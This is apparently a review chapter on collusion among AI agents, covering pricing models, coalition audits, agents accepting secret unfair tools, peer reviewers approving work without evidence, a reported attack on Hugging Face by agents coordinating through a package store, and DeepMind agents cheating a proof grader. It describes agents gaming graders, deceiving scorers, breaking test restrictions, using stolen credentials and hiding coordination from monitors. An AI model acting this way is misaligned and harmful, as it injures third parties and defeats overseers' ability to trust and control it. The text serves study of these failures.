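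The high prices in the model in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) come from correlated behaviour and a mistaken inference, so whether they count as collusion depends on the definition. Forcing one seller to cut its price would distinguish this behaviour from collusion sustained by retaliation, because the rival would not retaliate. Cao and Hu dropped the word "collusion" from the title when they revised the paper in June 2026. They add that using different AI providers, making the advice less consistent or following it less often would all push prices towards the competitive level.

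The retraining assumption is the weakest part of the model. Cao and Hu point to AI companies that collect users' conversations for training, but this does not show that those companies train their models on sellers' profits. Correlated advice may harm consumers even without this retraining. Using a different theoretical model, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) find in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* that consumers are worse off when firms' pricing algorithms make more similar predictions.

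Neither theory fully explains the experiments with language models. Unlike Nisan and Zerah's learners, the agents could plan ahead, and they did not undergo the retraining on profits during play that Cao and Hu assume. When agents agree on minimum prices in messages, the simplest explanation is that they recognise the benefit of a cartel and propose one. In experiments without messages, researchers would need to force a price cut to tell whether prices stay high because of a threat of punishment or a shared preference for high prices.

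## Collusion inside groups meant to cooperate

Unlike competing sellers, agents that divide up the tasks in a software project should share a single goal, but some of them may still work together towards a different one. Two agents might keep the easy tasks for themselves, for example, or approve each other's work without checking it. Since any team has to talk and coordinate, this collusion can be hard to tell apart from ordinary teamwork.

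### Measuring what a coalition costs the group

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, look for collusion in tasks where they can calculate how well the whole group should do. They describe each task as a distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP), which consists of:

- agents, each of which controls one or more variables, such as the time at which it will attend a meeting
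- a finite list of values for each variable
- scoring functions, each of which depends on some of the variables

Every agent should try to maximize the objective, which is the sum of all the scores. If each scoring function involves only two agents, a DCOP is a pairwise network game in which every player's payoff is that sum. The agents are then a team in the game-theoretic sense.

A coalition is a subgroup of at least two agents. Suppose F is the intended objective and x* is the best possible arrangement. The auditor keeps the agents outside the coalition at some baseline, adds the coalition's choices, and calculates

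loss = F(x*) − F(coalition's choices, others' baseline choices).

The coalition is "Δ-collusive" if the loss is at least Δ. When the best arrangement is uncertain, the auditor instead uses the result that the agents reach without collusion.

Suppose four agents stand in a line and each chooses task 1 or task 2. Each of the three links earns 1 point if the agents at its ends choose different tasks. The agents can earn at most 3 points in total, by choosing 1, 2, 1, 2 or 2, 1, 2, 1. Two neighbours then form a coalition and both choose task 2, perhaps because it is easier.

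| Baseline | Coalition | Resulting choices | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | Middle pair | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | First pair | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | Middle pair | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | First pair | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the first pair colludes, the group loses 1 point relative to one baseline and 2 relative to the other, although the two baselines are equally good. The measure therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice by the auditor. It also assumes that the other agents don't respond. If they adjusted as well as they could, the loss would be 1 in all four cases, because only the link inside the coalition would have to score 0.

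Two agents that both chose task 2 by mistake would reduce the group's reward as much as two that colluded, so a loss alone doesn't prove collusion. A coalition can also gain at its teammates' expense without lowering the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use two more measures. The first is the coalition's advantage, which is the average extra reward the other agents could have earned by changing only their own choices, minus the same average for coalition members. If the others could have earned 3 more on average and coalition members 1 more, the advantage is 2. The second is a score from 0 to 5 given by a judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that reads the agents' messages for signs of collusion.

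Agents may also care about both the group's objective and their own. Nakamura and colleagues describe such an agent as maximising

(1 − λ)F + λF_c,

where F_c is the coalition's objective and λ is the weight it receives. Suppose the middle pair's own objective is worth 3 if both choose task 2, and 0 otherwise. From the baseline 1, 2, 1, 2, cooperating is worth 3(1 − λ) and colluding is worth (1 − λ) + 3λ, so the pair colludes if λ is above 0.4. Language models do not calculate λ. It is the auditor's way of describing how they behave.

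### A private channel between teammates

Nakamura and colleagues use the term "unprompted collusion" for agents that behave as if λ were above 0 although their prompts ask only for cooperation. To look for it, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well as the public one. The prompt did not suggest that the two collude. They tested 19 models with and without the private channel in the same ten random set-ups. In a further version, they told the pair that it was a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward.

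| Change after adding the channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

An increase in 11 out of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If it had none, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the advantage would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time.

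Averaged over all the models, the judge's score rose by a statistically significant 0.51 points without any instruction to collude. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real effect. The abstract's claim that most models have a propensity to collude in this test is therefore based mainly on what the models wrote, and there is little evidence that they acted on it.

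GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. When the researchers expanded its test to 50 set-ups, the private channel raised the coalition's advantage by 2.18, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its effect had already looked large, and they describe the result as exploratory.

### Is unprompted collusion harmful?

In the paper's example of an unprompted message, one agent tells another which task it plans to take, explains that the task suits its skills, and adds "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The intended objective penalises duplicates, so this message helps the whole group. It is not collusion if collusion has to come at the expense of others or of the intended objective.

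By contrast, an agent in the version with instructions proposed nudging the other agents towards making posters so that the pair could "stay clear of the heavy poster work". Here the coalition's benefit comes directly from its teammates' extra work.

The judge's scale does not clearly separate collusion from normal cooperation. In the simplest version, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and a score of 4 means strong collusion with explicit coordination or secrecy. An average rise of half a point could therefore come from more teamwork, and the judge may also give a higher score just because a conversation is private. Three people who rated 36 of the transcripts agreed with one another about as well as the judge agreed with them. This supports using the judge in place of human raters, but doesn't show that the conversations did any harm.

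Nakamura and colleagues found that the system worked much as usual when the pair had no instruction to collude. They acknowledge that the channel gave the pair more room to communicate, so secrecy may not explain the effect. Giving the same pair an extra public channel would help separate the two explanations.

Two agents could still use a private channel to claim the best tasks before the others can object, even if every message is polite. To detect this, an auditor has to check which agent ends up with which task.

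### Plans that agents do not carry out

Agents sometimes agree on a collusive plan and then choose something else, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The models whose messages became most suspicious were not the ones whose coalitions gained the most. Among the pairs with instructions to collude, the correlation between the change in message suspicion and the change in coalition gains was −0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

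One explanation is that colluding is difficult. In a task where agents chose software jobs, coalitions of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they chose first. Better jobs were still available, so Nakamura and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coordination. Coalitions also gained a smaller advantage when given detailed instructions to deceive teammates than when simply told to maximise the coalition's reward.

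A coalition's success also depends on which agents belong to it. In a simulated hospital system, most agents each managed one department, while one agent distributed supplies. Coalitions that included the supply agent and pursued their own reward usually gained an advantage. The overall result stayed close to normal, so an auditor who looked only at that would have missed them. Coalitions of departments were less successful because they had fewer ways to influence the others.

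Agents could also hide their coordination in ordinary-looking public messages, so a transcript without suspicious messages does not rule out collusion. Some researchers look for it in models' internal activations instead.

### How the communication network changes the result

Colluders can also mislead teammates, and their success depends partly on who can talk to whom. In a meeting-scheduling task, Nakamura and colleagues had some GPT-4.1 mini agents spread false claims, for example that a colleague was away all week.

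When each colluder lied about a different colleague, few agents in a complete or star network believed the claims. Messages in these networks need to travel at most two links, so agents could easily compare a claim with what others knew. When all the colluders told the same lie about one colleague, belief in it on most networks rose roughly in proportion to the number of colluders. Repetition seems to have influenced these agents much as a visible majority influenced the agents that chose letters.

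The repeated lie convinced more agents, but lies about many colleagues did more damage to the overall schedule.

The researchers also tested three persuasion tactics in the software task: presenting a poor choice as helpful, claiming authority, and offering a favour in return. In their published averages for three models, persuasion helped the coalition in only 13 of 27 combinations of model, network and tactic, although they conclude that it generally helped. It did so in seven of nine combinations on a star network, but in only three of nine on a complete network and three of nine on a random one. Each average covers just five random set-ups, so this is only weak evidence that a star makes persuasion easier. In the worst cases, persuasion left the coalition worse off because both colluders tried to take the same attractive job.

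### An offer of an unfair advantage

The agents with a private channel did not choose it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept a secret advantage they could refuse without penalty.

The experiments used two games with four agents each. Liar's Bar is a bluffing game in which agents play cards face down, claim that the cards match a target, and risk elimination if they lose a challenge. In Cleanup, agents compete to collect apples, but the apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted. The agents therefore share an interest in cleaning it, although each would prefer others to do the work. Agents can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

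One agent was offered either a secret communication channel or secret strategic hints, and was told that the tool was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but their answers changed when Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools differently.

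| Offer | Qwen2.5-72B accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hints, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret channel, neutral description | 58% | 100% |
| Secret hints, neutral description | 90% | 49% |
| Fair tools available to every player | 100% | 0% |

A model that refuses a tool described as "unfair" might therefore still accept the same tool if the offer left that word out. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offers. A concern for fairness does not easily explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, because the model refused fair tools and accepted secret ones that were described neutrally.

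The game's instructions affected some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models did not change their answers.

Accepting a tool also did not guarantee an alliance. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. Mixing models may therefore make a group harder to corrupt, but only if the colluder approaches an agent that refuses.

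In games with four small open-weight models, active alliances coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead. Part of this result comes from the models following instructions, because the hints in Liar's Bar told partners not to challenge each other.

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the desired answer throughout. This is reasonable when the offer says the tool harms others, but less clearly so when the description is neutral, since a private channel is an ordinary tool for teammates and an agent may not realise that its rivals lack one. Both games also reward agents for beating the others, so the results may not apply to agents that share a task.

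### Approving work without the evidence

Agents that check each other's work can undermine their shared task without a private channel. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, of Stanford University and Georgia Tech, tested this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (September 2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the experiment and reproduces its main rules.

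Two copies of a model work together for ten rounds and remember earlier rounds. In each round, each agent completes its own task, such as checking a program for bugs. The agents then exchange messages and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. An agent must reject its partner's work unless it has received the complete log, a record of every tool the partner used. Logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives.

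Both agents receive 10 points each time either one accepts correct work or rejects faulty work. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B completed about 87% of its tasks correctly, so two agents that always follow the rule can expect 2 × 10 × 0.13 = 2.6 points per round, while two that always accept can expect 17.4. The better the agents are at their tasks, the more points they lose by following the rule. After most rejections, an agent also receives feedback that its verdict was wrong.

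An article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, gives three overall figures for the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested. Luo and colleagues confirm the first figure, putting it at 93.6%. They also recalculated each model's results on 10 of the 50 task sequences, and the averages are close to all three figures.

| Measure | Rzeczpospolita | Average of the recalculated results |
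|---|---|---|
| Sequences in which both agents accepted without the log at least once | 94% | 92% |
| Sequences in which this became the norm | 79% | 77% |
| Rounds in which both agents accepted without the log | 66% | 63% |

The press figures therefore appear to be accurate, but they don't show how much the models differed. In the recalculated results, both agents accepted in 14% of rounds with Gemma 4 31B and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at its own tasks, but its agents still accepted each other's work without the log in 82% of rounds.

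Agents usually followed the rule at first, then gradually persuaded themselves to break it. After each round, they wrote a private note about what they had learned. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first broke it. One agent in Luo and colleagues' study wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

### Collusion, or a response to an impossible rule?

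The agents could always have obeyed the rule by rejecting. Their prompt included the instruction to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so accepting without the log broke a clear instruction. But no acceptance could comply, and obedient agents repeatedly got feedback that they were wrong. A human reviewer in this position would probably complain that the rule was unworkable, but the agents could only accept or reject.

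It is also doubtful how much the agents coordinated, because each can learn on its own to break the rule. Unlike a seller in a cartel, who is tempted to undercut the others, an agent in this game can expect more points from accepting whatever its partner does, since the game adds up the points for the two verdicts.

According to Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of cases. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually reached the same conclusion without discussing it. The Claude result looks more like correlated behaviour than collusion, since the two agents were copies of one model and received similar feedback.

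Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen agent to follow the rule and paired it with an untrained one. The untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. The partner's training made little difference, so most of the rule-breaking in this model seems to come from what each agent learns separately.

*Sticky Collusion* used a shorter version of the same experiment with three models, and several of its results suggest that the agents were adapting to a bad rule:

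- Pairs that never received a reward never both accepted without the log, in 150 rounds per model.
- When the experimenter let complete logs through and made one agent's work faulty, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.
- When an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether the log had arrived, all 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful, although the truth cost their partner 10 points.

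Another result in Rzeczpospolita suggests the same thing. When Shi and colleagues rewarded agents for acceptance itself, mutual acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. Agents that only maximized points would have accepted more often. Instead, these agents seem to have broken the rule when they could justify doing so as a way to reach accurate verdicts.

In *Sticky Collusion*, the experimenter told pairs that had begun to collude that they would receive no more rewards and that the rule still applied. The pairs continued to accept each other's work without the log in 56% of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper therefore treats starting to collude as a reasonable adaptation, and sees the problem in the pairs' persistence.

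Agents also broke the rule when following it would not have stopped them from approving good work. In one version of Luo and colleagues' experiment, untrained Qwen agents accepted without the complete log in 47.5% of their verdicts, even though messages were long enough to carry it. Some of these agents had received a log with only minor formatting changes, but the rate is still 35% under a more lenient check. The repaired channel in *Sticky Collusion* shows that agents use a log when they have one, but it doesn't show that they insist on getting one.

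"Collusion" is therefore a fair description of the pairs that agreed to ignore the rule, but most of the others needed less coordination than the word implies. This affects how an operator should respond, because blocking messages would not stop agents that relax the rule separately.

The review was of little use in either case. When logs could not get through, untrained Qwen agents accepted about 81% of the faulty work and 71% of the correct work, so their approval did not indicate that the work was correct.

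## Coordinated rule-breaking in large groups of agents

The pairs that approved each other's work without a log had a rule that made honest approval impossible. In July 2026, many agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI similarly had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They found a way to contact one another, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

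METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents coordinated. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

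### An improvised message board

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Every agent had its own task and score, so neither the payoff network nor the communication network should have had any links. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw.

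The agents all installed software from the same internal package store. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realised that other agents could see the names of folders it created there. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

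The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer didn't check whether they had used the specified flaw, but the agents believed it would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. According to METR, they could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

### How the agents organised themselves

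About ten hours after the board began, an agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the board's founder and started assigning work. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that originated with it.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They set up personal mailboxes, named "owners" for shared files, and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another's actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules often worked, but not always. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied.

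A lone agent could not have run some of the group's experiments. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scorer. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran. These programs could not help the agents that submitted them, and a faulty one might have made its agent fail. Other agents volunteered to disable their own target programs to see whether an easier version would load. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to take part.

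Some agents described this as altruism, but many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own just before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

This met Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion because the agents coordinated towards a shared goal at the expense of the test's purpose.

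### Why they attacked Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Once another agent confirmed that this worked, hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

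Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The model labelled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The two accounts therefore overlap, especially as records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked.

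Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but continued to use stolen credentials. When an agent asked the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some saw no way to do it or thought it wasn't their job, while others reported their concerns to the board instead.

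The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their messages. To read the transcripts, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. The figure of 700 attackers also depends on the model's classifications. About 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked, although METR saw only small, obvious tests of this technique.

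### Two months of warning signs

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May 12, when an agent in training left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. An internal team noticed activity on this earlier board around May 26.

On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run could continue. Heavy agent traffic brought the store down on July 4. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents had a new board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before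 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The main model in the attack was being trained while an earlier board was in use, so it may have learned to look for one. Anderson adds that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a directing agent also contributed. This may have made them more likely to accept assignments from strangers.

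A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, after the attack had ended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models had been operating under reduced safeguards.

### Coordination between separate runs

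On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported coordination between agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the institute's cybersecurity tests, agents pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. According to Anderson, agents in different test runs coordinated through public code repositories, and some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

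Running agents separately therefore doesn't isolate them if they can all write to the same website. An agent can leave files or accounts that others can find even after its run has ended. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where a later group of agents found the message board after July 13 and adopted its system of signed messages. Anderson considers the UK case less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but does not say how many runs or agents it involved.

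Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes another case from mid-June. Researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task was to retrieve information from the web, and they were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

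### A cheat among 100 mathematics agents

In all these cases, the agents communicated in ways their developers had not intended. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Google DeepMind released in September 2026, instead describes agents that were allowed to talk. The researchers had designed the experiment to study collaboration, and The Next Web gives a full account of it in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

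In one experiment, researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a public board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library. In the prompt, the researchers forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect and reject any attempt to bypass the check.

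After 57 minutes, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent, prover-theta, then discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The grader accepted the result. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The system published Prover-theta's false proofs in the library, where agents looking for useful techniques found them and worked out the method without any persuasion from Prover-theta. Clark reports that agents later also spread the method through messages.

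The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Number of agents | Response to the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheat, 63% opposed it. Clark notes that some agents that converted to cheating also reported the flaw and proposed fixes, so opponents and converts overlapped somewhat. The Next Web says the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but these figures come from only one.

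The scoring discouraged honest work because each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof passed, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to a cheat. Some agents that switched to cheating also noticed that nobody was punishing the cheats, and one concluded that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

### Why the opposition failed

The whistleblowers used the same channels that had spread the cheat. Prover-beta checked the library, warned three other agents privately and said it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the cheat worked, chose not to use it, posted a public warning and left the experiment. Others asked the organisers to cancel the credit earned by cheating and reopen the problems.

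None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. They also could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

At least one whistleblower, prover-phi, suspected that the researchers had planted the problems to test the agents' alignment. Agents may behave better when they suspect a test, so a smaller share might object in ordinary work.

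The DeepMind researchers argue that fixing the grader would not be enough, because cheating agents can find new flaws faster than developers can repair them. They recommend letting agents help set the rules and increasing penalties for repeat violations. Both ideas come from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, the researchers also call for "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" and warn that agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones.

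The experiment supports only part of this advice. It shows that agents can use an open library to detect fraud. But it had no comparison group without open channels, so the claim that closing them drives agents to create hidden ones is based on incidents like the one at OpenAI. The experiment also doesn't show how effective monitored channels are, because nobody read the complaints in time to act on them.

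The Next Web claims that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw by itself, but other agents learned the method from the library. Without the library, each would have had to find the flaw independently.

### How the cases differ

The cases differ most in how much the agents objected. The table leaves out the German wiki, where less is known about the agents' incentives and whether any of them objected.

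| | Attack on Hugging Face | UK institute's tests | DeepMind's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Improvised board in a package store | Public code repositories and shared accounts | Board, direct messages and library provided by researchers |
| Incentives | Pass an individual task, often an impossible one | Complete a cybersecurity test | Be the first to submit an accepted proof |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, but reduced safeguards on the models | Anderson gives no details | Automatic grader, but nobody read complaints during the run |
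| Dissent | Rare, and no agent alerted a human | Anderson reports none | 24 of 100 agents objected |

Several differences could explain why so many of DeepMind's agents objected and so few of OpenAI's did. The two groups used different models. DeepMind's agents also had a channel for complaints, while some of OpenAI's saw no way to reach a human.

The agents' incentives also differed. In DeepMind's experiment, every agent was competing for the same problems, so the payoff network was complete and each cheat left the honest agents worse off. At OpenAI, an agent that cheated on its own task did not harm the others, and its discoveries could help them, so helping one another was easier to justify.

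How agents entered the group may matter most. DeepMind's system put false proofs in a library that all the agents used. OpenAI's agents usually found the message board while they were already looking for a way to cheat, so agents with stronger objections to cheating may never have seen it.

### What the group added

Sharing discoveries can make an attack possible even if no agent becomes more capable or more willing to break rules. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making any given one. If the agents work in isolation, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of making all three, and the chance that any of them does is less than one in a million. If they share what they learn, the group has about a 50% chance of making each discovery and a 13% chance of making all three.

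The real attack also combined discoveries by different agents, though less evenly. One agent found the credentials and the way to extract data, and another later gained the ability to run programs on Hugging Face's servers. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The programs that reported on the scorer are the clearest example.

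But METR is unsure how much the coordination helped the agents with their tasks. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and its members warned newcomers not to look at flags that would have earned them full marks. Isolated agents might have made the same mistake, since the belief that they should avoid the flags came from the test's instructions and a published paper about it. On the board, however, this belief spread quickly, and hundreds of agents built their work around it.

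It is harder to tell whether the group made agents more willing to break rules. Some agents cited the behaviour of others. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents that reached the board during the attack also joined in very quickly. Five of DeepMind's agents provide more direct evidence, because they held back from cheating until they saw others do it without consequences.

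There is also good evidence that many agents were willing to break rules before they met the group. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to get around its network restrictions on May 8, before the first notes appeared. Two agents independently broke out of part of their test environment on July 9. METR examined 100 attackers and found that only 21 were motivated in part by helping other agents, and 25 by assignments from other agents. These counts cover only the reasons agents wrote down, so they may miss some of the group's influence.

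Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and that those who did find it may have welcomed a justification for what they were doing. The 90% participation rate covers only agents that sought out or stumbled on the board and stayed, so it is weak evidence of how a typical agent among the tens of thousands would have responded.

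The two explanations are compatible. Agents that were already looking for a cheat could have found one another and then gone further than they would have alone. There is fairly strong evidence that the group increased what they could do, but the evidence that it changed what they were willing to do comes mainly from their stated reasoning and a few converts.

Separating these effects would require a comparison with isolated agents. Researchers could randomly assign agents to four groups and give each group the same impossible tasks and the same total computing budget. The first group would work in isolation, the second would see only other agents' technical findings, the third would see only that others were breaking the rules, and the fourth would see both. Random assignment would prevent the agents most inclined to cheat from choosing their own group.

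METR's transcripts can't provide this comparison, because OpenAI selected them by searching for signs of the attack or for use of the board. Neither Clark nor The Next Web describes a version of DeepMind's experiment without the shared library. Repeating the OpenAI test with the original model would also be difficult, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and told METR that its own researchers could not use it.

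## Does a group of safe agents make a safe group?

Most safety tests involve a single agent. Anderson finds only two tests of groups in the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. A developer who deploys a group after testing its members one at a time is relying on an argument like this:

1. Each agent is safe when it works alone.
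2. The tests cover what the agent will meet in the group.
3. Combining safe agents preserves safety.
4. Therefore the group is safe.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each of them can fail.

### How safe is each agent?

Tests can show that an agent rarely fails, but not that it never does. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If 700 copies each face one similar situation and fail independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one fails. A single failure may be enough to make the group unsafe if other agents copy it, as some did when one of DeepMind's mathematics agents discovered a way to cheat.

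Mathematical proofs of safety also have limits. Several of these proofs concern corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a well-known model in which an agent is corrigible because it is unsure what a human wants. The result assumes that the game is played only once, the human is rational and human feedback has no downside. Minor changes to these assumptions can make even a single agent incorrigible.

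Many of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face seem to have been willing to break rules before they met, so the attack is not a clear case of safe agents forming an unsafe group.

### Situations that a single-agent test leaves out

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for group failures in 15 small simulations. The table shows six of them.

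| Task | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in sequence plan a patient's treatment | Whether prompts call a biased agent highly experienced | Wrong plan in 10 of 10 runs with the description, 0 of 10 without |
| A model handles ambiguous travel and trading requests | Whether it works alone or starts a chain of agents | Always asked for clarification alone, never in a chain |
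| Ten agents assess a false news story and another gives the verdict | Nothing | Wrong verdict in 6 of 10 runs |
| One drone tells another how valuable different locations are | Nothing | 72 of 128 reports false |
| Three agents choose steps of a project that needs all three steps | The prompt and the steps' rewards | All 3 runs failed when two steps paid very little for the time they took |
| One agent tries to send another a secret number past a monitor | Nothing | No successes in 10 runs |

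In the treatment experiment, one agent recommended the correct plan from medical guidelines. The next agent, whose prompt described a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse one. An auditor and a summariser followed. When their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, both chose the worse plan every time, although the prompts also included a note that authorities can be wrong. Testing the summariser alone would not have revealed this deference.

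In the experiment with ambiguous requests, GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it worked alone but never did when it was the first agent in a chain, in four scenarios with three trials each. Interaction can't explain the difference, because the first agent received the user's request directly and had not yet heard from any other agent. The more likely cause is the prompt that gave it a role, such as turning a request into an itinerary. Developers could have found the problem by testing that agent by itself with its real prompt.

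The drones are a better example of a problem that needs a second agent, because a drone working alone would have had nobody to mislead. The first drone saw the whole map and told the second how valuable each location was. Its main goal was to maximise the team's score, and its secondary goal was to maximise its own. It made false reports in all eight runs, often understating the value of the best locations and then taking them itself. But Huang and colleagues didn't test a drone with no score of its own, so some of the false reports may have been mistakes.

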